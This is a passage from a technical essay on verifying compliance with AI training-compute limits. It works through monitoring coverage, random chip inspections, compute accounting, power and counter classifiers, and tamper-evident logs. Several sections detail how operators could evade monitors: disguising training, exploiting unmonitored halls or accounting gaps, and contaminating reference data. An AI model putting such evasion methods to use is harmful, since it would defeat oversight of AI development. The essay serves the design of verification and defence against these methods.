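| Chips three times as fast | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6% |
| All three changes | 9.5 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 1.1% |

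With all three changes, 99% coverage barely rules out a 10^26 run. If the operator keeps replacing its chips with faster ones and the verifier doesn't raise its coverage target, the largest run that could be hidden grows each year.

Gaps at different sites also add up. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, working together as one cluster of 100,000. On the assumptions of the example, one such site can do about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A verifier who judged each site separately might exempt all of them, since none could reach 10^26 FLOP alone even with no monitoring, but two together could. If spreading the work took 30% more chip-hours, an illustrative figure that Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily absorb, the operator would need a third site.

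This is why some proposals set the cut-off for monitoring very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would cover any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. An operator staying below that cut-off would need about 500 clusters to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year, compared with two if the cut-off were 5,000 chips. However, the lower cut-off would also require monitoring far more places.

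Shavit points out that a government could also pool chips across companies by making several firms each contribute a few to a shared training run. Ten operators like the one in the example, each with a gap of only 1%, could together hide 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. He proposes treating all operators as one large operator, which means adding up their gaps before comparing the total with the threshold.

Even if the bound stayed the same, it would offer less protection over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, though this may not describe the current rate. At the estimated rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, small enough to fit inside the original 1% gap.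 The verifier's claim that no 10^26 FLOP run took place would still be true, but it would no longer rule out the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch.

But the same improvements also let whoever has the most compute build even better models, so a rule aimed at the most capable models of the day can keep a high threshold. Baker and colleagues roughly agree. They doubt that verification can hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely, and suggest using it to oversee the newest systems while societies prepare defences. That seems right, because a fixed threshold creates a delay whose length depends on a rate of progress that the verifier does not control.

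### Why average coverage misleads

Suppose the 100,000 chips are split equally among twelve halls. Eleven have working sensors, which detect 90% of the training there. Each hall can perform about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, just enough for a forbidden run.

If the operator chose a hall at random, the probability of detection would be 82.5% (11/12 coverage × 0.9 sensor sensitivity). But an operator who knows which hall has no sensors will train there, which reduces the probability to zero.

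With the earlier prior of 20% and false-alarm rate of 3%, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of training to about 4% if the operator chose a hall at random, but would leave it at about 20% if the operator knew which hall to use.

A small improvement in coverage can therefore matter a great deal if it makes the largest gap too small for the whole run. If the same chips are divided among 24 halls and one is unmonitored, average coverage rises only from about 92% to 96%, but the unmonitored hall can perform at most 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator would have to do roughly the other half of a 10^26 FLOP run where working sensors could detect it.

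The verifier can also hide which hall is unmonitored. If every hall had a sealed box and only the verifier knew which box was empty, the operator could not pick out a safer hall, and the 82.5% would hold wherever the operator trained. The verifier would have to choose the empty box at random. Hiding the gap is much less effective when a sensor breaks down, because the people who run the building may well learn of the failure before the verifier does.

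### Checking a random sample of chips

Shavit's scheme applies the same principle to inspections. The firmware takes its snapshots of the model weights at random times and records a hash of each, a short code that matches only that snapshot. Later, the verifier picks chips at random for physical inspection. An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. The operator then has to produce the records of the training run that led to each snapshot. The operator must decide where to train before learning which chips the verifier will pick, so it can't count on any chip going uninspected.

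A simple formula gives the number of checks. Suppose D of an operator's N chips took part in forbidden training, and the verifier checks n chips at random. Each offending chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all D of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to 1 − p, where p is the detection probability the verifier wants, gives:

n ≈ N(1 − (1 − p)^(1/D))

With 1,000 offending chips among 100,000, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance, the verifier needs about 2,950 checks if there are 100 offending chips and about 25,900 if there are 10. Random checks would be a poor way to find a small training run, but they suit large runs because those have to use many chips.

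The formula assumes that a check always detects an offending chip. If it detects one only half the time, the verifier needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

Shavit's own calculation allows for the chance that a chip took part but saved no snapshot while it did. He finds the number of chips, s, to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

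H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the operator owns. H / aTC is the share of the operator's chips that the run needs. f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day, and Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days. The term 1 − e^(−f × Tm) is the probability that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot during that period. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days, this probability is about 95%.

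In Shavit's results for a 90% chance of detection with chips as fast as the H100, the workload depends strongly on the size of the training run.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Sixty checks amount to 0.06% of the chips, whereas continuous sensors in the earlier example needed to cover more than 92% of chip-hours to exclude a run of similar size. Sampling needs less coverage because the operator can see where fixed sensors are missing but cannot predict which chips the verifier will pick next month. Sampling also depends on each chip keeping its own record until an inspector arrives, so the data that could go missing is now on the chip. For that reason, Shavit counts a chip with signs of tampering as a detection.

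Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't show that the run exceeded the limit, because the operator could have stopped before reaching it. To be sure of catching runs that reach 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to set H at 5 × 10^25 and ask about every run above that size, including legal ones. By Shavit's formula, that raises the number of checks to about 150 a year.

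An operator might try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this raises the chance of avoiding detection by less than five percentage points, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Faster chips help the operator more, because a run of a given size needs fewer of them. With ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so this would require about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

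These numbers depend on a complete list of chips. If the 1,000 offending chips are missing from the list, the verifier can inspect the other 99,000 and find nothing. If half of them are missing, 300 checks give a detection probability of about 78% instead of 95%. Random checks can reveal that a listed chip is gone, perhaps because its owner secretly resold it, but they cannot find an unlisted chip. Shavit would build the list from the factories, since fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 could make chips with the fine detail needed for efficient training.

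He also concedes that some listed chips would have to be exempt, because AI chips are used for other work, such as climate modelling, and he knows of no simple way for firmware to identify training jobs. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor. In the 100,000-chip example, exempting 8% would leave enough unmonitored chips for a 10^26 run.

### Accounting for the remaining hours

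Compute accounting succeeds if verified work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. Baker and colleagues require a "sufficiently high fraction" of compute use to be explained, but neither they nor Scher and Thiergart give a percentage. The worst-case bound supplies one:

share that must be explained = 1 − threshold / largest possible output

The table applies this to operators of three sizes, assuming the same speed and utilisation as the original example. The middle column uses the halved threshold that Baker and colleagues suggest as a buffer.

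| Chips | To exclude 10^26 | To exclude 5 × 10^25 | To exclude 10^25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 21% | 60% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 96% | 99.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.92% |

A single standard, such as requiring every operator to explain 95% of its chip-hours, would be needlessly strict for the smallest operator and far too lax for the largest. An operator with a million chips could hide six training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in the remaining 5%.

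Accounting for an hour of a chip's time is hard because no instrument directly measures how much useful work the chip did. Baker and colleagues describe three methods for estimating it, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

One method is to compare the hours in which chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken, calculated by dividing its total operations by an efficient operator's hourly rate. The result depends heavily on the utilisation that the verifier assumes. Suppose an operator of 100,000 chips ran them at 40% utilisation all year and declared all the work, a total of 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50%, that work should have taken only 80% of the hours. The other 20% would look unexplained, and could hold three forbidden runs.

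If the verifier assumes 40% utilisation but the operator secretly reaches 50%, the operator can declare the work expected at 40%, finish it in 80% of the hours, and use the rest for 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP of hidden training while the accounts still balance. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high utilisation and help honest operators reach it, possibly with compensation. They also suggest monitoring the chips' physical signals for signs that the operator has found a more efficient method.

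Another method estimates the operations that the chips performed from measurements such as power draw, and compares them with the operations declared. Recomputation complicates this comparison. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because this is quicker than storing the result and fetching it later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP could be recomputation or an undeclared second run. If the verifier accepted that ratio across the whole year in the 100,000-chip example, an operator who avoided recomputation could hide 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The verifier could forbid recomputation, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make training substantially less efficient.

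Even an accurate power reading can be consistent with several amounts of work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. Given its power reading, the first could have done either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second either 200 of job A or 100 of job B. The operator claims that the first server ran job A and the second ran job B, for a total of 200 operations, when in fact the jobs were the other way around and the total was 400. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier reject any explanation in which the operator could obviously have done more work by swapping the jobs.

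The last method compares each chip's physical signals, such as its pattern of power use over time, with those expected from the declared work. An hour counts as explained if the patterns match. An operator could try to evade this check by squeezing the declared work into fewer hours while keeping the pattern intact, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how practical that is.

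Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computation an operator could hide from power readings. On A100 chips, an operator who kept energy use the same as for the declared work could still hide computation equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity. That leaves at most 59% explained, far below the 92% that the example needs. Under their most restrictive conditions, they found a value of 0.059, which leaves about 94% explained. If "capacity" means the 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP that the chips achieve in practice, this is enough to exclude 10^26 FLOP of hidden computation but not 5 × 10^25. If it means the chips' theoretical peak, 0.059 is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and neither amount can be excluded.

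Scher and Thiergart think it is easier to show what chips could not have done. In their example, a group of 128 chips whose external connection is too slow for sharing gradients can do only about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year on its own. As long as the connection stays that limited, the verifier can count all of the group's hours as explained under a rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, without recomputing any work or knowing what the chips computed or how efficiently. The weak point is the bandwidth assumption, because researchers are steadily reducing how much data distributed training has to exchange.

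Billing records provide a useful second check on rented chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies add up the hours in each customer's logged jobs and compare the total with the hours they billed. A job missing from the log would leave billed hours unaccounted for. The audits could apply only to customers above a set number of hours a quarter, which would spare small users but give large ones a reason to split their work among several accounts. This comparison doesn't work for the operator in the running example, which trains on its own chips and so has no bills to check.

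### Layers that fail together

If one kind of monitoring leaves too large a gap, the verifier can add a second kind. This helps less if both fail for the same reasons.

Suppose a network tap and a power sensor each miss 5% of chip-hours. If their faults are unrelated, both miss the same chip-hours 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), which in the 100,000-chip example leaves room for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If they share a power supply and always fail together, the overlap is the full 5%, which leaves room for 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator who can cause faults in both will make them coincide, so the verifier should use the larger figure unless something prevents the operator from doing so.

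The same reasoning applies to detection. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features on the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They don't estimate how often each would fail. For illustration, suppose every layer misses half of all violations. The table compares layers that fail independently with layers that share a weakness. The shared weakness causes all six layers to miss the same 10% of violations, which are included in each layer's 50%.

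| Number of layers | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with a shared weakness | Missed if all failures are shared |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17.9% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.7% | 50% |

Extra layers cannot bring the share of missed violations below the 10% caused by the shared weakness. A verifier with six layers would gain more by reducing that weakness from 10% to 5% than by adding six more layers. Extra layers also produce more false alarms. If each layer has a false-alarm rate of 3% and the false alarms are independent, six layers will raise at least one in about 17% of innocent cases.

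An incomplete list of chips is the most obvious shared weakness, since taps, sensors and on-chip features all miss a hidden data center. Baker and colleagues identify a similar dependence in chips designed to block forbidden work. Before those chips can protect anyone, governments have to find the factories that make them and perhaps the older clusters that lack the feature, probably using intelligence and satellite images. Taps and power sensors may also rely on the same cameras and tamper-evident seals to reveal interference.

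The three layers that rely on people fail for different technical reasons, but they also have a weakness of their own, which is that a small, carefully chosen and closely supervised team could defeat whistleblower programs and interviews. This is difficult for large projects because they involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, although they expect automation to reduce the number of people needed.

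Layers can also work better together than they would if they were independent, though. To defeat the technical layers, a state might need people to find flaws in the hardware, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into a factory. Each of those people could talk, so trying to create a gap in the sensors may make the verifier more likely to hear about it from a person.

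## How well monitoring detects training in controlled tests

The detection probabilities in the calculations so far were assumptions. Researchers have begun to measure them by running known workloads on a few chips and checking whether a monitor can identify which ones are training.

### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari published the broadest of these tests in June 2026. They recorded nine chip counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised 421 of the training runs as something else. They report 162 distinct workloads, but their category counts add up to 149 in one place and 152 in another.

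They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window by 166 features, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. They divided the runs into five groups and tested a forest on each group after fitting it to the other four. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group, so the forest could not score well just by memorising part of a run.

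The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (the recall, which corresponds to the detection probability) and 3.06% of the windows without training (the false-alarm rate). If a verifier put the chance that a chip was training at 20%, one window without an alarm would lower it to about 0.3%.

The method carried over well to new hardware. Each of nine GPU models was tested with a classifier fitted to the other eight, and accuracy was 100% for eight models and at least 99.4% for the other. Accuracy was much lower when the classifier was fitted to only one model, and it often fell below 50% when that model was a consumer card and the test model was a data-center chip. A verifier therefore needs recordings from many kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every kind.

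### Training in disguise

An operator who breaks the rule will probably disguise the training, and the best disguise would be one the verifier has never recorded. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round, they devised new disguises to defeat the current classifier, then refitted the classifier with recordings of them. Once the classifier had examples of a family, it detected that family 100% of the time. To estimate how well it would detect an unfamiliar disguise, they left each family out of the fitting data in turn.

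The table shows the results and the probability of training given one window without an alarm. The calculation uses a starting probability of 20% and the false-alarm rate of 3.06%.

| Disguise left out of the fitting data | Detection | Probability of training after silence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four families using several GPUs | 99.6–100% | 0.1% or less |
| Average of all families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% | 1.2% |
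| Hardest family designed without access | 59.1% | 9.5% |
| First family designed with access | 87.4% | 3.1% |
| Second family designed with access | 42.6% | 12.9% |

The high detection rate in the first row is encouraging because a 10^26 FLOP run needs thousands of chips working at once. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the rate partly to the traffic between chips, which the operator would also have to disguise.

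The 95.2% average is a poor guide to how often the monitor would catch a determined cheater. A cheater would not pick a disguise at random, so the lowest detection rates matter most, and even those may be too high for a disguise on its first use. In the last round, when the evader had full access to the classifier, detection fell as low as 6% before refitting. With a monitor that weak, the lack of an alarm is almost no evidence that training did not happen, and the verifier would have no reason to refit the classifier until it discovered the disguise some other way.

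Rahman and Tajdari treat an operator with that kind of access as a disaster scenario, equivalent to theft from the regulator. They still released their classifier so that others could test it. A verifier who did the same would benefit from outside scrutiny but would also give every operator the access that made the last round so damaging.

### What 98% accuracy leaves out

These rates apply only if every reading arrives, every reading is authentic, and the verifier knows about every chip.

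Rahman and Tajdari left out eight of the 1,404 runs because each had produced fewer than five readings. This hardly matters in a laboratory, since the detection rate would fall by less than one percentage point even if all eight were training runs and counted as misses. But a verifier who applied the same exclusion to an operator's chips would discard the very runs that a cheating operator wants to hide.

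The 98.2% is a share of only the windows that the classifier received. If 10,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips send no readings, the classifier receives the same windows from the other 90,000, and classifies them with the same accuracy, whether the 10,000 spent the year training or idle.

Ensuring that the readings are authentic would require hardware that protects them from the operator through signed and tamper-evident channels. Kimpson and colleagues, who studied how much computation can be ruled out from power readings, observe that tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters do not yet exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical tampering as an open research problem, especially where the attacker may be a state.

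### Other signals and what they cost

Rahman and Tajdari contrast their readings, which add almost no overhead, with WAVE, a system published by Xu and colleagues in 2026 that identifies inference workloads from 24 internal performance counters. They report that WAVE is 87–93% accurate but that its profiling tool adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. WAVE's accuracy is not comparable with theirs, because it distinguishes kinds of inference rather than inference from training. The overhead would make continuous monitoring impractical, and occasional sampling would leave most hours unmonitored.

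An external probe avoids the overhead and does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work on one H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models absent from the fitting data. They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. When the disguise was unfamiliar, the detection rate was at least 99% for three of the four disguises they tried and between 48% and 88% for the fourth (95% interval across 17 language models).

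An additional rule raised detection of the fourth disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used for tuning, but it did add some on held-out recordings. The hardest disguise to detect in this study was also the hardest to detect with chip counters, which suggests that the weakness is not specific to one classifier. The four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69% on the models for which they report the slowdown, a large delay for an operator planning a run of several months.

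Kimpson's detector, fitted only to permitted work, flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing hidden training. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The tests did not include the disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two studies. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, not that it was training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time.

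Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues study a harder case, in which the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that hosts it. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. On an Nvidia T4, answers took longer when a small language model was running on the same chip, and longer still with a larger one. In another test, the verifier stores a block of random data in the chip's memory and, at unpredictable moments, requests a result that depends on it. The answer comes late if the operator has moved the data elsewhere to free the memory.

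These timings indicate how busy a chip is, but a verifier needs much more information to identify training. Some of the puzzles also keep the chip working continuously and use a lot of power, although the occasional memory test uses less. Puzzles have an advantage over counter reports when data go missing, because an unanswered puzzle counts as a failed test rather than a gap in the record. The verifier would still have to distinguish a refusal from a network fault.

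### Tests on degraded records

Rahman and Tajdari shortened the windows but did not test the effect of removing counters or deleting stretches of readings. Accuracy was still 98.15% with five-second windows, so short fragments of a damaged record may be useful if they are intact and come from the right moments.

They also calculated how much arithmetic each of 286 deliberately awkward non-training jobs did per byte of data it moved. For 101 of the jobs (35%), the result fell within the range for training, so a verifier relying on that figure alone, without the pattern over time, would have mistaken them for training.

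Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate of their undisguised recordings in steps, to 1/256 of the original. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%, with a low of 92.1% at an intermediate rate. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, so the discarded samples had added little.

However, a slower meter can lose the signal abruptly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data center. They looked for a cycle that repeats about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients. They set the alarm threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate in five-minute windows.

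| Simulated meter | Training windows detected |
|---|---:|
| 2 readings a second or more | nearly 100% |
| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | no better than chance |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |

If a data center stored only one-second averages, this method would miss about two-thirds of the training windows, even if coverage calculated from chips and hours alone were 100%. The chip counters worked at one reading a second because their classifier could also use other signals, such as memory use.

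Kimpson tested what happens when the recordings of permitted work are incomplete. The detector uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and a second to choose the alarm threshold. When both sets lacked idle periods, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately.

When idle periods were missing only from the first set, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so its output looked the same as that of a good monitor on a compliant chip. Similarly, when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of the hardest hidden run fell to zero.

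The verifier can guard against this by running some known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. In Kimpson's tests, the working monitor flagged 100% of the windows of known training, while the monitor with the missing idle recordings flagged 0.17%. Obvious training doesn't expose the contaminated monitor, which still flagged more than 99% of it, so the known training has to resemble the hidden training the verifier is worried about.

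### False alarms across thousands of chips

If 100,000 chips are doing permitted work and the verifier checks one 30-second window from each, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% produces about 3,060 false alarms. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so checking all of them would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day.

Most alarms would be false even if some training were taking place. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were training, one check would flag about 989 of them and about 3,030 of the others, so about three in four alarms would be false. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the flagged windows contained training, but training made up 62% of the runs.

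If the errors are independent, a chip doing permitted work has only about a 2% chance of going an hour without an alarm. A verifier who waited for a chip to go a whole day without one would almost never see it happen, whatever the chip was doing.

The errors may instead cluster in a few unusual workloads. About 3,000 chips might then trigger alarms all day while the rest triggered none, and inspectors could investigate those workloads once and record the explanation. Tests lasting minutes are too short to show which pattern a verifier would face.

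Requiring several flagged windows before acting can reduce false alarms. Kimpson raises an alarm only when the detector flags three of five consecutive windows. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 3.06%, this happens by chance in about 0.03% of groups of five windows. The 100,000 chips would still produce about 16,000 false alarms a day. If errors persist from one window to the next, the rule reduces false alarms much less.

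The verifier can also raise the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more training. The first row of this table uses the measured rates, and the other two rows are invented to show the trade-off. The probabilities are for a single chip with a prior of 20%.

| Threshold | Detection | False alarms | False alarms in one check of 100,000 chips | Training, after silence | Training, after an alarm |
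|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As measured | 98.9% | 3.06% | 3,060 | 0.3% | 89% |
| Higher | 90% | 0.3% | 300 | 2.4% | 98.7% |
| Highest | 60% | 0.01% | 10 | 9.1% | 99.9% |

At the highest threshold, inspectors get a manageable number of alarms, and nearly all are worth following up. But a chip that raised no alarm still has a 9.1% probability of training, about 30 times the probability at the measured threshold. A verifier who wants to certify that no training took place needs the absence of an alarm to be strong evidence, and so must accept more false alarms than one who only wants alarms worth investigating.

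Large training runs ease this conflict because the verifier can count alarms across chips. At the highest threshold, one check would produce about 600 alarms from 1,000 training chips and about 10 from all the other chips. As with repeated monthly checks, this works only if the misses are independent, and a disguise that defeats the classifier on one chip may defeat it on nearly all of them.

Evidence can also accumulate over time. For each five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it into a number e:

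e = 1 / (2√p)

An unremarkable window with p = 0.25 gives an e of 1, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The monitor multiplies these values as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5^5 is 3,125. If the windows are independent when no training takes place, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the monitor raised three false alarms.

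Kimpson and colleagues tried this test on the strongest disguise they found, which hid up to 73% of individual windows. The test caught 44% of the simulated runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If it raised no alarm, a 20% probability of training would therefore fall to about 12% after an hour and 3% after a day. Monitoring for longer would catch few additional runs, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence was not growing on average. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train a model to the same standard by 93%.

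### From minutes to months

At the speed assumed earlier, a 10^26 FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours. Rahman and Tajdari's whole data set covers about 117 chip-hours, and their average run lasted less than three minutes. They argue that their results are a lower bound on what monitoring can achieve, because a real monitor could add other signals to the nine counters. Those signals could help, but detection could still be worse in a working data center than in their test, where every reading was authentic and the records were nearly complete.

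Kimpson provides some evidence that classifiers can perform badly on new recordings, even from the same model of GPU. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One missed the hardest hidden run entirely, and the other caught it but also flagged every window in which the chip was processing users' prompts, which is ordinary inference. A verifier could not have told from either classifier which of these failures to expect.

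Signals also change from day to day. Kimpson found that a monitor using a short reference recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same permitted workload on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run the recording came from. References recorded over several days worked much better, but all the recordings were made in less than a week. Over several months, an operator would also update its software, serve new models and replace failed chips.

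Short tests are especially weak evidence about rare errors. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but the true rate during text generation could still be up to about six an hour.

The small number of disguises limits the conclusions more than the number of readings does. Rahman and Tajdari analysed 26,496 windows but only four families of multi-GPU disguise. Even if those four were a random sample of every disguise an operator might invent, catching all four would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than 53% of new disguises would succeed (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). They were not a random sample, and a state with its own engineers could try methods that two researchers using standard software did not.

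Some features of large runs favour the verifier. More chips have to exchange gradients, the verifier has many more windows in which to catch a mistake, and a disguise that reduces efficiency becomes very expensive. An undisguised run on thousands of chips would probably be easy to recognise. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with up to eight GPUs, and the networks that connect separate machines behave differently.

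Of these studies, only the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues models a whole data center. Its training component comes from an earlier model based on published measurements, whose developers could not test it quantitatively because measurements of whole data centers are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference component themselves and have not checked it against measured power data. They plan to record real training across many GPUs with an external meter, but do not yet have the hardware.

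## Record systems that reveal missing entries

Monitoring in a working data center will sometimes fail to deliver a reading, so the verifier needs a log in which a missing entry is easy to see. Such a log keeps a gap from being mistaken for a reading of zero, though it can't recover the lost data. The verifier can then weigh the gap as evidence and calculate how much training could have happened during it.

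### How to build a log that shows its gaps

An ordinary log contains only events, so a broken monitor leaves the same empty record as a working monitor with nothing to report. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals, say once a minute, even when nothing is happening. A minute without a heartbeat is then a gap in the record, and can be distinguished from a minute in which the monitor was working and observed no activity.

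The monitor has to sign each heartbeat by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Otherwise the operator could unplug the monitor and send the heartbeats itself. Each heartbeat also needs to include something unpredictable, such as a random number the verifier has just sent, or the operator could record a day of genuine heartbeats and play them back later. Even then, a heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running. The monitor may be attached to the wrong cable, so the verifier still needs guards, cameras or inspections.

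Heartbeats do not protect entries from deletion after the monitor has written them. Numbering the entries helps, because a jump from 102 to 105 means that two are missing. An operator who can edit the file could renumber the rest, so each entry also includes a hash of the one before it. As in Shavit's snapshots, the hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Renumbering entry 105 would change its hash, which would no longer match the copy inside entry 106. Correcting that copy would change 106's hash, so the operator would have to update every later entry too. If the verifier already holds the latest hash, the operator cannot change the verifier's copy to match.

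The operator can keep the entries, which may contain trade secrets, and give the verifier only their hashes, an arrangement called a cryptographic commitment. Short entries need some random data added before hashing, because otherwise the verifier could guess their contents by hashing likely values.

The operator has to hand over the hashes before the verifier chooses which entries to check. An operator that knew the choice in advance would need convincing records for those entries only. Once it has committed to every entry, it must be able to produce any entry the verifier chooses, and one it can't produce counts as missing even if the log looked complete.

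Commitments don't reveal entries that were never written, so the verifier also needs a second measurement of the same activity from an instrument the operator doesn't control. If the records are complete, the two totals should agree. Electricity is the obvious choice for this measurement because every calculation uses some.

### A log with two missing hours

Suppose a monitor in a hall of 1,000 chips writes one entry an hour, and the verifier receives the entries below. The hashes are shortened to two characters.

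| Entry | Hour | Busy chip-hours | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---:|---|---:|---|---|
| 101 | 00:00–01:00 | 300 | 7c | a4 |
| 102 | 01:00–02:00 | 310 | a4 | 9e |
| 105 | 04:00–05:00 | 290 | d8 | 51 |
| 106 | 05:00–06:00 | 300 | 51 | b3 |

Entry 105 includes the hash d8, which doesn't match any entry on file. The monitor must therefore have written an entry 104 that later disappeared. If the monitor had been switched off for two hours instead, its next entry would have been number 103 and would have included 9e, the hash of entry 102. If the operator finds a backup, the verifier can use d8 to check that entry 104 is genuine, then use the hash in entry 104 to check entry 103.

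A database that stored the gap as zero would show 1,200 busy chip-hours for the six hours, but the true figure could be as high as 3,200.

The electricity supplier's meter can narrow that range. Assume, for illustration, that a busy chip uses 1 kWh an hour and an idle one 0.2 kWh, and that the meter recorded 1,920 kWh over the two missing hours. If every chip had been idle, the hall would have used 400 kWh. Each busy chip-hour adds 0.8 kWh, so the remaining 1,520 kWh represent 1,900 busy chip-hours. The total for the six hours is then about 3,100 busy chip-hours.

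The chips were therefore running at almost full capacity while the records were missing, though what they were doing can't be determined from the meter. At the speed assumed earlier, they could perform at most about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP in the two hours, so an operator would need about 35,000 such gaps to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. This gap alone is harmless, but if gaps keep occurring during the hall's busiest hours, the verifier has good reason to assign them a higher likelihood ratio.

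The verifier needs hourly readings for this check. On a monthly bill, the two busy hours would add only about 0.3% to the hall's usual consumption.

Different faults leave different traces:

| Heartbeats | New hashes | Other evidence | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | Arrive | Operator cannot produce the entries | Operator lost or withheld them afterwards |
| Arrive | Stop | Meter shows little power use | Chips were idle |
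| Arrive | Stop | Meter shows heavy power use | Monitor lost its connection to the chips, or work bypassed it |
| Stop | Stop | None | Monitor or its link failed, or someone switched it off |

The verifier can use these traces to find where the record was interrupted, but usually can't tell whether anyone interrupted it on purpose. The table also applies only if a properly connected monitor would have recorded the work. If the operator's own software decides what to log, the operator can omit a job without creating a gap in the numbering. The main proposals differ most in who writes the entries.

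### Recording all traffic at the boundary

One approach is to record everything with equipment that both sides can check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for all traffic between a data center and the outside world.

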